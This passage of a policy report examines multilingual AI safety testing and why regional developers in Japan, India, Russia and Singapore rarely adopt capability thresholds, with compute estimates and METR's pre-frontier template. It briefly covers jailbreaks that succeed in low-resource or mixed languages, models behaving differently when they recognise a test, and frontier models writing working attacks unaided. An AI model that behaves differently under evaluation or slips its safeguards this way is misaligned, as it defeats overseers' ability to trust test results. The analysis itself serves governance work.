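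Models were not always safer in English, however. In IMDA's 2026 exercise, social and cultural pressure worked better in English. In the joint test, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages. The Canadian testers found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often the models gave unacceptable answers, though they did not test jailbreaks in Cantonese.

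Guardrails may struggle more with local knowledge than with language. Those that Tasawong and colleagues tested scored about 36 points lower on requests for locally taboo content than on general prompts, even when both were in English. Some of this drop may come from the scoring method, which gives lower scores when fewer of the prompts are harmful. But the guardrails also scored about 21 points lower when judging answers, where the researchers counted doubtful cases as harmful. Qwen3Guard, the best guardrail on RabakBench, scored only 45.9 out of 100 on the taboo prompts in regional languages. Translating more English training data would probably not fix this.

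### Are regional models safer in their own languages?

The evidence does not show a general advantage for regional models. On harmful prompts translated into Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION v4 scored 88.5, slightly above the 87.5 of a Gemma 3 model of the same size and below GPT-4o's 92.3. On local taboos, SEA-LION scored 64.7, Gemma 65.3 and GPT-4o 59.7. These differences are small, and SEA-LION's developer helped run the test.

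SEA-LION did better when the researchers told the models to consider the relevant country's norms. Its score on taboo prompts in regional languages rose by 7.3 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 1.5 and Llama 3.3's by 2.7. Regional training seems to have given SEA-LION useful knowledge that it did not apply without the instruction. Companies using the model could add such an instruction at almost no cost.

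These scores measure whether a model recognises harm in someone else's text, not whether it answers safely itself. The closest comparison for safe answering is the Indian study by Mondal and colleagues, in which Sarvam-M did badly and was only slightly better than a small Gemma 3 model.

In the AnswerCarefully experiment, a Japanese model gave many harmful answers until its developers added Japanese safety examples to its training. This suggests that a model can learn a language well without learning what to refuse in it, so developers have to train for safety separately.

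### Automatic graders and human disagreement

Paying people to read thousands of answers in ten languages is expensive, so most researchers have a language model grade them. In the joint test, people also graded the answers, and their grades differed from the automatic grader's in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Errors of this size could hide or exaggerate the gap with English that the test was meant to measure.

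When the automatic grader wrongly accepted an answer, the most common reason was a warning at the start. In one case, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model gave practical advice along with legal warnings. The grader accepted the answer, but a person judged that it encouraged an invasion of the man's privacy.

The amount of digital text in a language does not fully explain these errors. Japanese has far more than Kiswahili, yet the mismatch in Kiswahili was no more than 5%. Different institutes graded different languages, so the Japanese annotators may have been stricter. With only a few annotators per language, the test cannot show whether a mismatch came from a bad automatic grader or an unusually strict annotator.

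Grading errors can also make a model look less consistent than it is. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety label in all 12 Indian languages, but a single different label is enough to count as a disagreement. If a model behaved identically in every language and the grader mislabelled a random tenth of its answers, all 12 labels would be correct for only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers in this study, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By another of the study's measures, the models' consistency across languages ranged from 58% to 85%.

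People also disagree about what is harmful. In Thailand, insulting the royal family is illegal while criticising it is not, but some Thais consider criticism inappropriate too. Tasawong and colleagues asked four annotators to judge each request for taboo content and its answer, and labelled cases without a clear majority "sensitive". The three guardrails they examined in detail usually scored these cases as clearly safe or clearly harmful rather than somewhere in between. A company could send such cases to a person, but only if its guardrail can flag them as uncertain.

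In the joint test, models responding in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which annotators linked to politeness in those cultures. This makes refusals harder to grade, because a grader that looks only for blunt phrases would miss many of them.

### When models have seen the test

Publishing a dataset lets other developers use it, but its questions can also end up in training data. A model can then score well because it has learned the answers. AnswerCarefully has separate training and test questions, which reduces this risk only if developers don't train on the test questions.

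Preferred Networks planned in 2025 to evaluate its systems with AnswerCarefully and use the results in training them. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but if the company repeatedly adjusted a model to the same test questions, the final score would be poor evidence of how the model handles new ones. A score is more informative if the developer states which part of the dataset was used for training.

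A model might also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. If models recognise tests more easily in English than in Tamil, for example, part of the measured safety gap between the two languages could come from that difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) investigates this with 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Claude Opus translated the prompts, and native speakers checked only a small sample.

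### Weapons and cyberattacks

Almost none of these tests measures dangerous capabilities. Suzuki and colleagues focused on everyday risks and deliberately excluded misuse by experts. Most of the other tests measure how models and guardrails respond to harmful requests, not the knowledge the models contain.

The cybersecurity prompts in the joint test check whether an attacker can manipulate the model, and IMDA's 2026 exercise checked whether people could extract data from an application. Neither measures how much a model could help someone attack another organisation's network.

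Korea AISI comes closest to describing such a test, because it lists Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, among the datasets for the second joint test. But Vij and colleagues describe only three datasets, which do not include Cybench, so their results do not show how well the models could hack in any language.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken when people write in languages with little digital text or mix several languages. The paper covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. A developer that tests for dangerous knowledge only in English may therefore find the knowledge but overestimate how well its safeguards block access to it. That would be a serious mistake for a regional developer,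 whose users mostly write in other languages.

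## Why few of these developers adopt capability thresholds

In December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework for managing severe AI risks. Nine belong to American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None comes from Japan, India, Russia or Singapore. METR found capability thresholds in every framework except those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, so G42 was the only one of the three non-American companies with thresholds.

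The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts, found that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025. But in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none. There is no sign that any developer from the four countries had published one by the end of November, though a company may have described an internal threshold in its 2026 Hiroshima answers.

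### How far behind the models are

The simplest explanation is that regional models cannot do what the thresholds describe. In April 2026, Sarvam 105B scored 18 and Sarvam 30B scored 12 on an index that combines several benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the index that month with 60. The best open-weight models, from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

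Sarvam 105B also trailed open-weight models of about its size, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which scored 33. On TerminalBench Hard, a set of difficult tasks done through a computer's command line, it scored 1.5%, compared with 20.5% for Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. A model that fails nearly all of these tasks is unlikely to run a cyberattack by itself, though it could still help a person with parts of one.

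These scores cover only one Indian developer. NTT and Rakuten chose the competitors in their published comparisons, so their models are hard to place on the same scale. A general index could also miss a specialised skill, such as finding flaws in source code, which NTT's new security system can do.

Weak models cannot be the only reason, because G42, Naver, Cohere and Magic have frameworks even though they are not at the frontier. None of the four is among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute selected, mainly for the capability of their models. DeepSeek had no framework, although one of its models scored 52 in April.

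A developer can also set a threshold long before any of its models comes near it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached. Sarvam's low scores give good reason to expect that its current models would stay below a threshold, but they don't explain why it has no rule for later models.

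### Compute lines in the law

No law in the four countries requires a developer to publish capability thresholds, and the foreign laws that come closest apply to much larger models. The EU's compute cutoff for models with systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

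California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must update it at least once a year, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A California State Assembly analysis describes the law's targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

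Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 12% of the European line and 1.2% of the Californian one.

Rakuten AI 3.0 is a much larger model, but Rakuten has not published how much training it added to its DeepSeek base. Suppose that it kept DeepSeek V3's 37 billion active parameters and trained on another 5 trillion tokens, the top of the range it had planned for its government-funded model. Counting DeepSeek's original 14.8 trillion tokens as well, the total is

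6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (19.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU line | Share of California line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10²³ | 7% | 0.7% |
| PLaMo-100B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12% | 1.2% |
| tsuzumi 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 1.7% |
| Rakuten AI 3.0, including its base | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 4.4% |

NTT and Rakuten both earn far more than the Californian law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, but they use too little compute to be covered.

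That could change when the Japanese joint venture Noetra opens its planned computing centre in 2028. If each of its 27,500 GPUs sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a model trained on the whole centre would pass the European compute threshold after about four days and the Californian one after about six weeks. Noetra might never devote the whole centre to one model, but these laws could become relevant to Japanese developers sooner than one would expect from their current models.

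The law seems to affect what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But Anthropic's first policy dates from 2023, and most of the other frameworks followed the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul. Companies can adopt thresholds without a legal duty to do so, but the lack of a duty makes it easier to go without them.

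### The cost of testing

A threshold is of little use unless the developer can tell when a model has reached it, and the testing can be expensive. METR's 2024 protocol for testing whether a model can carry out harmful tasks on its own was meant to take a small team about a month and cost up to a few million dollars, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes autonomy evaluation protocol for AI risks*. The protocol covers only one type of risk, and testing whether a model can help with biological weapons needs different experts.

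Such a test could cost a regional developer more than training the model. Sarvam 105B took an estimated 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, that is about 510,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million. The same calculation for a model at California's compute threshold gives about $140 million. Both figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, but they show why a test that costs a frontier developer a few percent of its training budget could double or triple a smaller company's budget.

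The methods are also hard to use without experience. METR released its testing resources as a "beta" and expected users to find many bugs and mistakes. Even the richest developers skip some of the testing. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without the model's help.

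Cost is a much weaker reason for not writing a policy. METR gives away templates, and a company can get outside help, as G42 did. Siméon Campos, the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, said that SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). SaferAI also produced the scoring study by Stelling and colleagues, so the study's score for G42 is not fully independent.

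Companies could also share the cost of testing. A task force at Japan's AI Safety Institute has so far worked on identifying problems with an existing common environment for safety evaluation and considering new functions for it. Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, SB Intuitions and Preferred Networks among the task force's members. If the environment included tests for cyberattack skills, these five of Japan's main developers could use them without each hiring its own specialists.

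### What governments and customers want

Governments in these countries mostly want models that work in local languages and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* describes AI sovereignty, a country's control over its own AI, as a central organising principle of government action in 2025. The Indian government calls for models trained on "Indian languages, local data, and real-world contexts" in the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). Japan's GENIAC programme set Rakuten benchmark targets but no general safety requirement.

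Business customers care about issues such as privacy, reliability and protection from leaks, and the second version of the Hiroshima questionnaire reflects many of these priorities. It has long lists of checkboxes on data protection, secure testing and copyright, but only one checkbox and one open question on capability thresholds. A company that wants to answer well has far more reason to improve its privacy controls than to write a threshold for biological weapons.

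Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, is an example of a developer under these pressures. According to METR, its framework covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outcomes. These risks matter to companies that use its models. The framework has no capability thresholds, and it scored lowest in the study by Stelling and colleagues. Their criteria concern catastrophic risk, so the score is a poor measure of how well Cohere protects its customers.

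This explanation has the most direct evidence, because the governments have published what they ask for. It also applies to Sber and Yandex, since Russia's 2026 law offers support for models that protect technological independence and traditional values. The evidence is still circumstantial, because the developers have not explained their decisions and a company could meet all these demands and still adopt a threshold.

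### Relying on the base developer

A company that adapts someone else's model may expect the original developer to have tested it for dangerous capabilities. That expectation is reasonable for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, because both companies have frameworks with capability thresholds. AI Singapore and ELYZA, which have built on those models, can at least read what the original developer promised to check.

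Relying on the base developer's safety framework is much less reasonable for the many regional models built on DeepSeek, Qwen or Mistral, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had not published one as of June 2026. The law may not fill this gap. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, even though they were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

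A company that modifies another developer's model and stays below the EU's one-third compute cutoff is also exempt from most EU duties. This can leave a model for which neither company has set a capability threshold or accepted a legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

Preferred Networks and Sarvam, which train their main models from scratch, have no base developer to rely on.

### Who took part in Seoul

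The best-known reason for a company to publish a framework was that it had promised to at the Seoul summit. Ten of the twelve companies on METR's list were among the sixteen original signatories. Naver and G42, the two companies most comparable to the developers covered here, both signed. The pledge may have led companies to publish, or the organisers may have approached companies that were already willing.

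The announcement in AGORA lists the companies that agreed but not those the organisers invited, so it does not show whether NTT or Sarvam declined, were not invited, or were not considered frontier developers. Russian companies are the most likely to have been left out for political reasons. The UK, which co-hosted the summit, had frozen Sberbank's assets in 2022, so an invitation to Sber would have been surprising.

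Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit, according to METR, which suggests that companies absent at first could still join. A developer can also write its own policy without an invitation, as Anthropic did eight months before the summit. Exclusion may explain why Sber and Yandex have no international deadline, but Russia's AI Alliance could have included thresholds in its own Code when it wrote a clause on advanced AI.

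### Why waiting is risky

The gap between regional and frontier models could close very quickly, because a developer can make up much of it by building on a downloaded open-weight model. Open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones by months since mid-2023, according to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. In April 2026 the gap between them on the Artificial Analysis index was 6 points. Sarvam's best model was 36 points behind the leading open-weight models, so Sarvam could have gained far more by building on one of them than it had gained over its previous generation of models.

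A regional developer that can choose its base model can change its level of capability in a single release, but a foreign base does not guarantee a strong model. Sarvam-M, which Sarvam built from a small Mistral model, scored only 8.

Some frontier models now have the skills that developers wrote their thresholds to address. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to the Future of Life Institute. It wrote working attacks without human guidance, some for less than $50 a run. If open-weight developers caught up within a year, a regional company could download a comparable model by mid-2027. Open-weight models may lag further behind in hacking than on a general index, and their developers may remove dangerous material from the training data. Even so, a company that downloads such a model before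 planning its safeguards would be starting late.

Better training methods also make compute thresholds less useful, since developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. SB 53 partly accounts for this. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must report each year on whether the law's definitions need to change, as the Carnegie Endowment explains.

Agents can add capability without new training. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* presents Fugu Ultra, a system released in June 2026 that divides difficult tasks among other companies' models. Sakana reports that Fugu Ultra matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on leading engineering, scientific and reasoning benchmarks. The companies whose models it uses can monitor what their own models do, but each may see only a harmless-looking part of a harmful task. Sakana is better placed to see the whole task, so it has a stronger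 reason to adopt a capability threshold than one would expect from its own training compute.

Sakana's research on self-improvement raises a similar problem. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* lists a project in which language models design better training methods for other language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine had already become much better at software repair with no change to its underlying model, so a rule based only on training compute would not have detected the improvement.

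### Are frontier frameworks worth copying?

A regional developer could reasonably argue that the companies with thresholds do not always take them seriously. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

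The twelve companies scored especially low on oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of them scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The study concludes that the frameworks may be more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

The Future of Life Institute's panel reached a similar view in 2026. It gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. The panel could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. It called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody has a defined duty to act on them.

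The institute campaigns on AI risk. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in its press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But seven outside experts awarded the grades, and they also gave credit for good work. The *International AI Safety Report* had likewise found that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed", according to the summary in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

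Anthropic has also weakened its pledge to pause, and now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. If the company with the best-rated framework can do this, a small developer may doubt that it would keep its own promise under commercial pressure. Legal penalties may not solve the problem. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers could therefore see a vague framework as the safer choice.

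These are good reasons not to copy a frontier framework word for word, but weaker reasons to have no threshold, since a better version could address the same criticisms with a measurable trigger, a named person who must act on it, and a public record of changes. A regional developer could write this for one or two risks in a few pages. The developer would also avoid the hardest problem that frontier developers face, which is what to do about a valuable model that has already crossed a threshold.

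### Lighter designs

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers that are not yet at the frontier. A company using it starts with cheap public benchmarks and runs expensive tests only if a model fails any of three conditions.

The model must score below set levels on every listed test of general ability, such as mathematics and programming, and on tests related to dangerous skills, including laboratory protocols and finding software flaws. The developer must also not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. The company publishes the scores with each release and regularly gives an outside auditor a forecast of when a model might exceed the limits.

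METR's template leaves the limits blank but lists reference scores to help companies choose them. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1%. A company would set its limit well below both. METR describes the template as an illustration, not a recommendation.

If a model fails a condition, the developer must test thoroughly whether it can help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks and automated AI research. If the developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it must put the matching safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can. Testers may sometimes rule out a capability by comparing the model with a more capable one that someone has already tested. This could save a regional developer a lot of money if the other developer has published its results.

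Whether a developer has to run the full tests depends heavily on which benchmark sets the limit. METR suggests placing the general limits below the best models of early 2024, and one of its examples is MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which GPT-4o scored 85.7%. Sarvam reports 90.6 for its 105B model, so under an MMLU limit it would already have to run expensive tests on a model that probably poses little danger. The same model completed only 1.5% of the command-line tasks on TerminalBench Hard, so a limit based on such tasks would not require the full tests. A company using the template today would need newer benchmarks and a rule for replacing them as they become too easy.

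The template also requires a developer to repeat the full tests when a new model uses at least four times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute adjusts the raw number of operations for better training methods. If a company had fully tested a model that took 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, it would have to test again at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or at half that if its methods had become twice as efficient.

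For derived models, this rule works only if the developer counts the base model's compute. Suppose the same company switched to DeepSeek V3 as its base and trained it on another 500 billion tokens. This additional training would take only 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, far too little to trigger a test. With DeepSeek's original 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP included, the new model would have used about 4.6 times as much compute as the old one, and the company would have to test it.

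The six-month rule is partly meant to catch improvements made after training, such as better tools or instructions. Six months is a long time for a company like Sakana, whose agents can rewrite themselves within a single experiment. Such a company could also repeat the tests whenever an agent gains access to a new type of tool or its score on a fixed set of tasks rises by a set amount.

Magic, an American start-up, found another way to postpone the work. In its policy, it names four dangers, gives illustrative levels for each, and promises to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. This takes less work at first than following METR's template, but outsiders have to trust Magic to recognise when a model counts as "frontier". A Japanese or Indian developer could avoid that ambiguity by naming a benchmark and a score and publishing both in its answer to question 1A of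 the Hiroshima questionnaire.
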